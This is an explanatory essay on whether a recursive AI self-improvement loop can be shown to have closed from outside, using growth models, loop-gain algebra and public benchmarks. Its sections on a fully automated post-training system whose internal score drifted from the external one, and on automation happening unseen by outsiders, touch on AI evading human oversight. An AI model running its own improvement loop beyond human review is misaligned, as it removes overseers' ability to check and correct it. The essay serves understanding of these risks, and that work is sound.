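# Whether a recursive self-improvement loop in AI can be shown to have closed from outside

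## What would it mean for the AI improvement loop to close?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. For most of AI's history, people did all of this work. By 2026 leading companies were handing a growing share of it to their own models. People began to ask whether the loop had "closed" or soon would, though they mean several things by "closed".

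Building a frontier model takes engineering and research. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about the company's own work, counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

In one cycle of the loop, a current model might write code to test an idea, such as a new way of filtering training data, and start a batch of small training runs. It then reads the results, discards what failed and proposes variations. If one of them works, the company adopts it for its next big training run, and the resulting model is somewhat stronger than it would otherwise have been. If the extra strength also makes it a better researcher, the next cycle starts from a better position.

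A better training method mostly raises algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a company needs to reach a given capability. It doubles when the compute needed halves. For example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the training compute a company actually uses. A company that doubles both has four times the effective compute, but the finished model's scores alone won't show how much of the gain came from better algorithms rather than more training compute.

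The time each trip around the loop takes also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It ranges from seconds for an AI agent redesigning the software wrapped around it, to months for better pretraining (the first phase of training, on a huge body of text), to decades for a new generation of chipmaking machinery. Ord expects the very quick loops to stop producing improvements early, since each affects only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

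### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The classic case for expecting this loop to run away comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

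The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and perhaps coining it, in writings of 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. *Seq Rerun Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the LessWrong contributor MinibearRex, reproduces a summary of the 2008 version, which says that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or explode when turned on itself, with almost no chance of anything that looks like progress on a human scale. If that were right, years of steady progress would mean that the loop had failed.

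But Good's argument establishes only that the machine can design a better one, not how much better or how much work the improvement takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as an unsolved quantitative problem and describes a pessimistic case, the "fizzle". In this case, good ideas become exponentially harder to find, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). When the AI system reinvests its gains, the improvement rises to log(w + log(w)). With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the first improvement is about 6.908, reinvestment raises it to about 6.915, and further rounds of self-improvement add almost nothing.

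The fizzle is an extreme case of rising difficulty, where each further proportional improvement tends to need more research effort than the last. Research effort here means the combined input from people, AI labour and experimental compute. Nobody has shown that difficulty rises that steeply in AI research, but a milder rise would be enough to make "unquestionably" too strong.

The other omission is bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list several candidates, including human judgement, training data, and chips for both experiments and final training runs. A model that can generate a thousand experiment ideas a day adds little if the company has enough chips to run only ten. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go, a principle software engineers call Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once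 Claude began producing more code. Uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done, is therefore different from the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up. Researchers who write code four times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### What people mean by "closed"

Cunningham and colleagues drew up a table of definitions because people use the terms so inconsistently. The weakest definition is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably meet this standard, and AI met it long ago. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" about as broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon taper off. By this definition, the loop closed years ago, and outsiders can know that without inside information.

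Full automation is a much stricter standard. Favaro and Clark use it when they define recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". "Closing the loop" is the last stage on their timeline, dated "20XX?", and they write that AI has not reached it and may never do so. In their account, Claude could already carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but was far behind at choosing goals.

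The table has a similar entry, "R&D automatability", which means that AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. Cunningham and colleagues add that being able to automate research doesn't mean anyone has done so. Slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs. A company might therefore have a system that can build its successor and still employ a full research staff, which makes headcount a poor clue for outside observers.

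Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. People may still work on AI, as long as their number doesn't need to grow.

This condition is hard to check because outside inputs never stay constant. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at frontier companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year. What counts as an outside input is also partly a choice. If revenue from better models pays for more chips, some of the growth in chips comes from the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues model that case separately, with a different threshold. Their basic model treats chips as an outside input, as does the sense of self-sustaining acceleration that matters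 most here.

The strongest sense of closure in the table is an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; the mathematics would stop describing reality at some point before that date. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date. For example, a measure of intelligence that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and kept to that pattern, would still be finite at every moment. Whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time depends on its whole future course, so even a company's own staff couldn't settle the question from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. There is a better chance of finding evidence for full automation or self-sustaining acceleration.

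### Two laboratories

Those two events can happen separately, though Good more or less treats them as one. Two made-up laboratories illustrate the difference.

Progress can slow down even when AI does all the research. Suppose a fully automated laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, and its first 10 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency takes a month. Each gain makes the AI researchers 10 percent more productive, but the easy ideas get used up, so the next gain takes 20 percent more effort. Each gain therefore takes slightly longer than the one before, and the ninth takes two months.

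In the staffed laboratory, fifty people choose every research direction and AI does the rest. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed. Here too, each 10 percent gain in efficiency raises what the laboratory gets done by 10 percent, but the next gain takes only 5 percent more effort. Each gain therefore takes less time than the one before it, and the sixteenth takes half a month, compared with a month for the first. The acceleration is self-sustaining even though people stay in the loop throughout.

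The acceleration may not last. Fifty people can judge only so many results in a day, and once they become the bottleneck, the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will help with some parts of building a model much more than with others. They would still count a spurt as a notable event.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of the whole system of people and machines that develops AI. It measures "operational closure" as the share of potential feedback that remains after passing through the development pipeline. This share can be high even when people play a substantial part, provided that the organisation evaluates and absorbs the AI's contributions efficiently. In Favaro and Clark's middle scenario, which they think is the most likely, gains compound while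 people still set directions and judge results. That loop is open by their definition, but depending on the numbers, it could still be a self-sustaining acceleration.

Loop gain is how strongly one round of improvement feeds the next, after allowing for rising difficulty. Acceleration sustains itself only if loop gain is above 1. At exactly 1, with outside inputs fixed, progress would continue at a constant percentage rate. The automated laboratory has a loop gain of about a half, because its output rises 10 percent while difficulty rises 20 percent. The staffed laboratory has a loop gain of about 2.

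Economists calculate the loop's gain from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency makes a model 2 percent more capable on some scale, and that 1 percent more capability adds a quarter of a percent to research effort. The product of these elasticities is 0.5, so 1 percent more efficiency adds half a percent to research effort. How much further progress that effort produces depends on how hard the next improvement is. A bottleneck at any step appears as a low elasticity, which reduces the product.

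Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he cautions that he isn't arguing by analogy. Each neutron released in the pile led on average to some number of further neutrons. While that number was below 1, the neutron level rose and then settled each time the physicists drew out a neutron-absorbing rod by a few inches. One more pull raised the number to 1.0006, and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down. In AI, the pace of progress corresponds to the neutron level. Enrico Fermi announced beforehand which pull would start the sustained climb, because he understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate it. Nobody understands AI research that well. An observer with only the neutron counter would have seen the level rise and settle after every pull until the last.

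### How the research literature grades closure

Researchers who build self-improving systems often judge closure by who validates an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and used this test to grade the degree of closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite or a proof checker scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the middle grade, with a human on the loop.

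A system called A-Evolve-Training appears to be the closest published example of a closed loop. It ran the entire post-training, the phase after pretraining that shapes a model's behaviour, of a model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds lasting several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep, with no human involved. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while the external score stayed the same, and it changed its search strategy to stop relying on the internal score.

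That is an impressive piece of automation, though people had fixed the objective and the range of options in advance. A good leaderboard score also doesn't show whether the improved model would make the next round quicker. The grades used by Chen and colleagues don't measure this either, so the automated laboratory could earn their top grade even if its progress were slowing to a stop.

### The view from outside

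An outside observer is anyone without access to a laboratory's internal data, including the public, academics, rival companies and most governments. Outsiders can test released models. They can also follow the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a human.

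These measures track the loop's output. Favaro and Clark concede that public benchmarks "can't reveal the impact AI systems are having on speeding up AI development itself". Chen and colleagues see the same problem in the research literature, because outsiders learn how frontier companies work only from what those companies publish, and the most advanced work is the most likely to be missing. Economic statistics may be even less useful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only one narrow skill, improving algorithms, so it could accelerate for a time without much effect on the abilities that the wider economy pays for.

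Measured progress stays steady if the feedback is weak, but it may stay just as steady for years if the feedback is strong and research is getting harder at the same time. It is unclear whether outsiders can tell these two cases apart, and whether steady progress is any guide to takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

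## Why can a failing loop and a working loop look the same?

When AI starts to help with AI research, progress speeds up, but this also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which slows progress down again. Measurements of how fast AI improves show only the net result of these two effects. Economists have an equation for this kind of process, and a little algebra shows what we can't learn from the net result alone.

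### The Jones equation

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who was writing about whole economies. Many growth models of the time implied that a larger research workforce would bring faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on outside factors such as how fast the population grows. Applied to AI, the equation is:

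dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research effort. The constant δ (delta) sets how much progress a unit of effort produces.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. People who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate each other's results, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

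The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder, the "fishing-out" effect. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ / A^β. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

To keep efficiency rising at a steady pace, research effort has to rise by β/λ percent for every 1 percent rise in efficiency. If that ratio is 2, effort has to quadruple each time efficiency doubles.

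### Adding AI's own contribution

The next step is to split research effort into what comes from outside the loop and what the loop adds:

L = H · A^φ

H is outside input, meaning the people a company hires and the compute it buys. The other factor, A^φ, is AI uplift. If A starts at 1, so does uplift. The exponent φ (phi) is the elasticity of research effort to efficiency: if 1 percent more efficiency adds half a percent to research effort, φ is 0.5. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives:

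dA/dt = δ · H^λ · A^(1−(β−λφ))

This has the same form as before, with H in place of L and β−λφ in place of β, so help from AI changes the curve the same way easier research would. An observer with a complete daily record of H and A could estimate λ from how progress responded when H sped up or slowed down. They could also estimate β−λφ, but not difficulty and feedback separately, because the effects of stronger feedback and harder research cancel out.

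An observer learns even less when growth is steady. If H and A both grow at constant rates, the ratio of H's growth rate to A's equals β/λ − φ, and the observer learns only that difference.

Loop gain, however, depends on a ratio. One percent more efficiency adds φ percent to research effort, which adds λφ percent to the speed of discovery, while rising difficulty subtracts β percent from the growth rate. Loop gain is therefore λφ/β, or φ divided by β/λ. A difference of 1 between β/λ and φ could be 1 minus 0, which gives a gain of 0, or 100 minus 99, which gives a gain of 0.99.

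### Three worlds on one curve

Suppose outside input and efficiency both triple every year, close to the rough figures Cunningham and colleagues use to calibrate their model. The three illustrative worlds below all fit that growth exactly.

| World | Difficulty (β/λ) | Feedback (φ) | Loop gain | Outside input after three years | Efficiency after three years | Research effort after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
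| No feedback | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27-fold | 27-fold | 27-fold |
| Moderate feedback | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 27-fold | 27-fold | 216-fold |
| Strong feedback | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 27-fold | 27-fold | about 530,000-fold |

With no feedback, people and chips account for all the growth in research effort. With moderate feedback, uplift doubles each time efficiency triples, so after three years AI multiplies what researchers get done by 8, and total research effort has grown 216-fold (27 × 8). Research is also harder in this case, by just enough to offset the extra effort. With strong feedback, a deliberately extreme case, uplift reaches nearly 20,000. Anyone working in the laboratory would notice this, but an outsider who tracked only H and A could not detect it.

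Even a freeze on outside input wouldn't show how strong the feedback is. Suppose that after three years every company stops hiring and buying chips, and that λ is 1 in all three worlds. Efficiency then rises 2.1-fold in the first year of the freeze, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third in every world. The strong-feedback world slows as much as the others, even though AI does nearly all the research there, because each further gain takes so much more research. If λ differed between the worlds, their curves would separate after the freeze, but the gap would measure crowding rather than feedback. Withholding AI from researchers would tell the worlds apart, but only a company could run that test.

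Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips run better chip-design software. The chip industry has therefore long had a feedback loop, yet its growth has been steady, with computing speeds rising roughly exponentially. Ord notes that sustaining this growth has taken more and more labour and capital. No one can tell from the growth curve how much of the work the design software did.

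Some sceptics infer more from rising costs than the algebra supports. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that if models were automating their own advancement, each improvement should take less human and computing effort than the last. Instead, annual research and development spending grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 over roughly the same period.

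Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a score capped at 100 percent has to level off. But the inference would fail with a better measure too. In the strong-feedback world, each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much outside input as the one before, exactly as it does with no feedback. Needing more input each time is decent evidence that the gain isn't above 1, but it barely helps distinguish a gain of 0 from a gain of 0.75.

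Estimates of how hard research is getting can have the same problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same equation and explains that A has no natural units, so data can determine certain ratios of the exponents but not each exponent alone. One of those ratios is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Nobody outside the laboratories has a direct record of research effort, so Tadepalli uses growth in laboratory staff instead.

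Measuring research effort by staff numbers is reasonable for years in which AI did little of the research. If uplift is already large, though, staff numbers leave out most of the growth in effort, and research looks easier than it is. In all three worlds, the growth of A divided by the growth of H is 1, but the true return to research effort, λ/β, is 1 with no feedback, about 0.6 with moderate feedback and 0.25 with strong feedback.

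### A laboratory with no people in it

Full automation doesn't have to bend the curve either. Suppose AI does all the research, so that H is compute alone. Ord describes a common way to model this, in which the amount of AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so φ is 1. (Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.)

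If β/λ is 2, this laboratory has a loop gain of 0.5, and β/λ − φ is again 1. Its efficiency triples every year if its stock of chips does, as in the three worlds above, but only doubles if its chips only double. The loop has closed in the sense of full automation, but the pace of progress still depends on how fast the company can buy hardware.

Chan and colleagues use r for the return to research effort after full automation, which is the loop gain in this simple case. They say that progress fades over time when r is below 1, which is true when software improves on a fixed stock of chips. A company that keeps adding chips can still progress steadily with r below 1.

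The handover from people to AI is more likely to be visible from outside. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems did expert-level research at roughly today's running costs, one frontier company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that so many artificial researchers would have a negligible effect, and that seems right. If a company switched overnight, its research effort would jump, and progress would speed up sharply before slowing to the pace its chips allow.

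Companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, while also buying more chips and hiring more people. The gradual handover spreads any spurt in progress over years, so people could easily mistake it for a good run of ideas or the effect of a larger budget. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders being able to see it.

### When the gain is above 1

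All the cases so far have a gain below 1. If the gain is above 1, efficiency grows faster and faster even when outside input stays fixed, and difficulty rising at the assumed rate never brings it back to a straight line.

For example, let β/λ be 1, φ be 1.2 and λ be 1, and hold H constant. If the first tripling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes a little under ten months and the fifth takes about five. An outside observer would eventually see this speed-up, but noisy data could hide a gain only slightly above 1 for some time.

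If the exponents are constant and outside input is growing, a gain of 1 or more would make the growth rate keep rising. A long record of steady growth therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration under those assumptions, but it is consistent with any gain from 0 up to just short of 1.

The opposite inference, from speeding up to a gain above 1, is weaker because outside input is never fixed in practice, and growth also speeds up if companies start buying chips faster. Better AI may have caused some of that buying. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop in which higher output funds further research, and finds that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns. An observer who sees acceleration has to work out how much of it came from outside input, and how much of that input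 was funded by gains from AI.

### When the exponents drift

The straight-line result depends on the exponents staying constant. That is hard to believe for φ in particular, because AI gave researchers little help until recently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of AI's effect on engineering work were still not conclusively above zero in February 2025.

This gives the sceptic a better argument than rising costs. Before AI helped, φ was close to 0, so we could infer how hard research was from the growth of H and A. Suppose β/λ was 1 then and has stayed there, while φ has since risen to 0.63 and outside input has kept tripling each year. Growth in efficiency would then rise noticeably, from threefold a year towards about twentyfold. For the curve to stay straight, difficulty must have risen by the same amount as feedback and at about the same time. That would be quite a coincidence,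 so steady progress through the years when AI began to help is some evidence against strong feedback.

It is not strong evidence, though, because there are reasons for difficulty and feedback to rise together. AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to check, and some of those run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 percent of the theoretical maximum, AI can at most double their efficiency, however good it gets at writing them.

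The effect of crowding may change too. Standard models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI argues in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible once automation greatly increases the number of "researchers", because only so much research can usefully happen at once. In the equation, λ would fall as uplift rose.

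φ is also unlikely to stay constant. Tadepalli objects to models that treat research effort as a single quantity, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, efficiency multiplies the AI workforce only on tasks that AI can already do, and people do the rest. If AI doesn't take over new tasks quickly enough, the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck and extra efficiency adds less and less.

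*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows what drift can do to the curve. In its model, capability x rises towards a frontier X, the most that the current research paradigm can deliver. The scale for x is logarithmic, so a constant speed means steady percentage progress. Research gets harder as the frontier approaches, and the paper measures this "hardness" as:

σ = b / (X − x)

Here b is a constant, which the paper writes as β, though it isn't the β of the Jones equation. Hardness doubles by the halfway point to the frontier and keeps rising without limit. Loop gain is χa/σ, where a is the potential feedback and χ is the operational closure, the share of that feedback that survives the development pipeline. If hardness were constant, this would be the loop gain of the Jones equation, with χa in place of λφ and σ in place of β.

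In this model, operational closure rises with capability and pushes the gain up, while hardness pushes it down. In the paper's "weakly supercritical" scenario, the gain starts at 0.75, passes 1 about a tenth of the way to the frontier, peaks at roughly 1.06, and drops below 1 again at three-tenths of the way. The paper places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, halfway to the frontier.

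In this scenario, the loop crosses the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, then falls back below it well before AGI. If we ignore the model's half-year delay, the pace of progress rises by less than 2 percent while the loop is above the threshold. From the start to AGI, the pace stays within 10 percent of its initial value.

Yet without feedback, the pace would have fallen to a quarter of its initial value by the halfway point, and AGI would have taken 24 years to arrive instead of about 13. An outsider can't observe the slowdown that feedback prevented. Even in the paper's weakest feedback scenario, where the gain stays well below 1, AGI arrives 2.7 years sooner than it would with no feedback.

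Those dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Mikhail Burtsev, who wrote the paper, chose the strength of feedback and the shape of the frontier to show different cases, and says the two can't be estimated separately from existing data. A new architecture or training method might also push the frontier outwards, which would lower hardness and raise the gain at once, so a loop's gain could rise above 1 several times.

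Burtsev also shows that measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal gain of 0.6, and each learns enough from the other's discoveries to add another 0.6. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a gain of 1.2, which would. Even a laboratory with perfect records of its own research could conclude that the loop was fizzling while the industry was accelerating.

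### Neptune and Vulcan

Philosophers of science would call this underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits two theories. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, by the Substack writer elsiejang1, applies the idea to recursive self-improvement, drawing on a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The workshop found that evidence would be unlikely to settle in advance whether automating AI research leads to rapid progress or to a plateau, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence.

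For example, a sceptic who expects a plateau might point out that AI models are bad at using a mouse and keyboard, and an optimist who expects rapid progress can reply that they just need better software tools. When AI automates a growing share of research tasks, the optimist sees momentum, while the sceptic replies that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the hard ones come next.

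Both sides are reasoning fairly. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that nobody can test a hypothesis on its own, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions may be wrong.

Elsiejang1's example is the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't following the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Le Verrier kept the laws and changed a side assumption, proposing that an unseen planet, later found and named Neptune, was pulling Uranus off course. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with prediction, he again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and the puzzle lasted until Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

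In the AI dispute, people often use β to reconcile a theory with the evidence. Someone who believes that feedback is strong but sees only steady progress can suppose that research has become harder. If progress speeds up, a sceptic can attribute it to extra chips or a temporary spurt. Either explanation might be correct, as when astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune, or might protect a mistaken theory, as when they proposed Vulcan, which does not exist. *From AGI to ASI* calls it unclear whether rising difficulty is already slowing AI research or whether partial automation will first raise its productivity dramatically.

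The dispute is partly about whether a bottleneck lies ahead and partly about how strong the feedback is now. No measurement taken today can fully settle the first question, because it concerns the future. The second is much easier and could be settled with a good measurement of uplift, though not with H and A. Astronomers could search the sky for the planets Le Verrier predicted, but outsiders have no comparable way to observe research effort inside a company, so they have to find out how much they can learn from public measures.

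## What can public measures of AI progress show?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both started rising faster in 2024. AI was giving AI researchers very little help then, so something other than the loop probably caused the acceleration.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI progress, because weak models score close to zero and strong ones close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which joins many benchmarks into one long scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha). The model's predicted score on the benchmark is:

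score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. If α is 1, a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 percent when it is one unit higher, 88 percent at two units and 95 percent at three. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

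The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the paper's original scale but 150 on the ECI, because Epoch AI chose to put GPT-5 at 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. Calling GPT-5 "15 percent better" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore meaningless. We can still ask whether scores are rising faster than before, since changing the unit multiplies the old and new rates of increase by the same factor.

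But that comparison depends on the method's S-shaped curve, which treats going from 50 to 73 percent on a test as the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95 percent. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, which could sharpen or flatten a bend.

Epoch AI found that, with the standard curve, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but it warns that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later models. Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. The best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.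 Several other upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so it is hard to tell whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The period since the bend is more relevant to whether the loop has closed. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. It rose 13.4 points in the eleven months up to GPT-5's release in August 2025, and 12.5 in the ten months up to Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026. Both rates are close to 15 points a year, even though AI was doing far more of the research by the end. Uncertainty in the scores could mask a small recent speed-up, because the 90 percent interval for Claude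 Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress.

### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent.

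In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new figures, gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone.

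METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, which is nearly four doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump also disappears at a stricter success rate, since the model's 80 percent horizon was on the existing trend or slightly below it.

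By April 2026 the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. The suite has about 230 tasks, and the tasks used for the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. When a model passes nearly every task, its horizon depends largely on a few long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. A model with a true horizon of 100 hours might score much the same as one with a true horizon of 400, so the measure could miss an acceleration that started now.

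Modelling choices also affect time horizon estimates, though less than the shortage of hard tasks does. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) calculated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent, and that 80 percent horizons should perhaps be about 20 percent higher.

Estimates for other skills are just as unsettled. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend, and AISI doesn't yet know whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

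### Counting discoveries instead of test scores

Another approach is to track discoveries by people and AI systems. For *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse all the public records of discoveries they could find in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They plotted each series over time and looked for a change in slope, marking January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might start to show. They focused on the total number of discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. They warn that some mistakes probably remain in the data and analysis.

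| Series | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws reported by Microsoft | 1,243 in 2025 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics preprints | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
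| Strength of the chess engine Stockfish | up about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | no sign of acceleration |

The clearest acceleration was in cybersecurity. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported security flaws rose 45 percent on the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose 10 percent. The most serious flaws also increased less than minor ones.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration likely but hard to measure. The number of preprints is a poor measure of their value. Five lists of well-known open problems had shown only three solutions involving AI in 2026, which they called weak evidence. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős showed a clearer rise, but its dates are unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of those problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025,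 including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier.

Algorithms are the closest of the three fields to the AI loop, and none of the seven algorithm series showed a clear change of slope. The series included file compression, the speed of a program that solves optimisation problems, the best known solutions to a public library of such problems, and the theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices. The most relevant was the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

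This is some evidence against a dramatic speed-up in algorithm research generally, but weaker evidence about the leading AI companies, which may not publish their best methods. Cunningham and Rush also note that Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping outsiders develop frontier language models. Public contests may therefore understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with its models. People may also have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve chess engines.

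### The flood of theorems

The evidence from mathematics soon became much stronger. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day and counted 63 percent of them as full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, was resolved in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder writes that this wave of solutions is unprecedented in the history of science.

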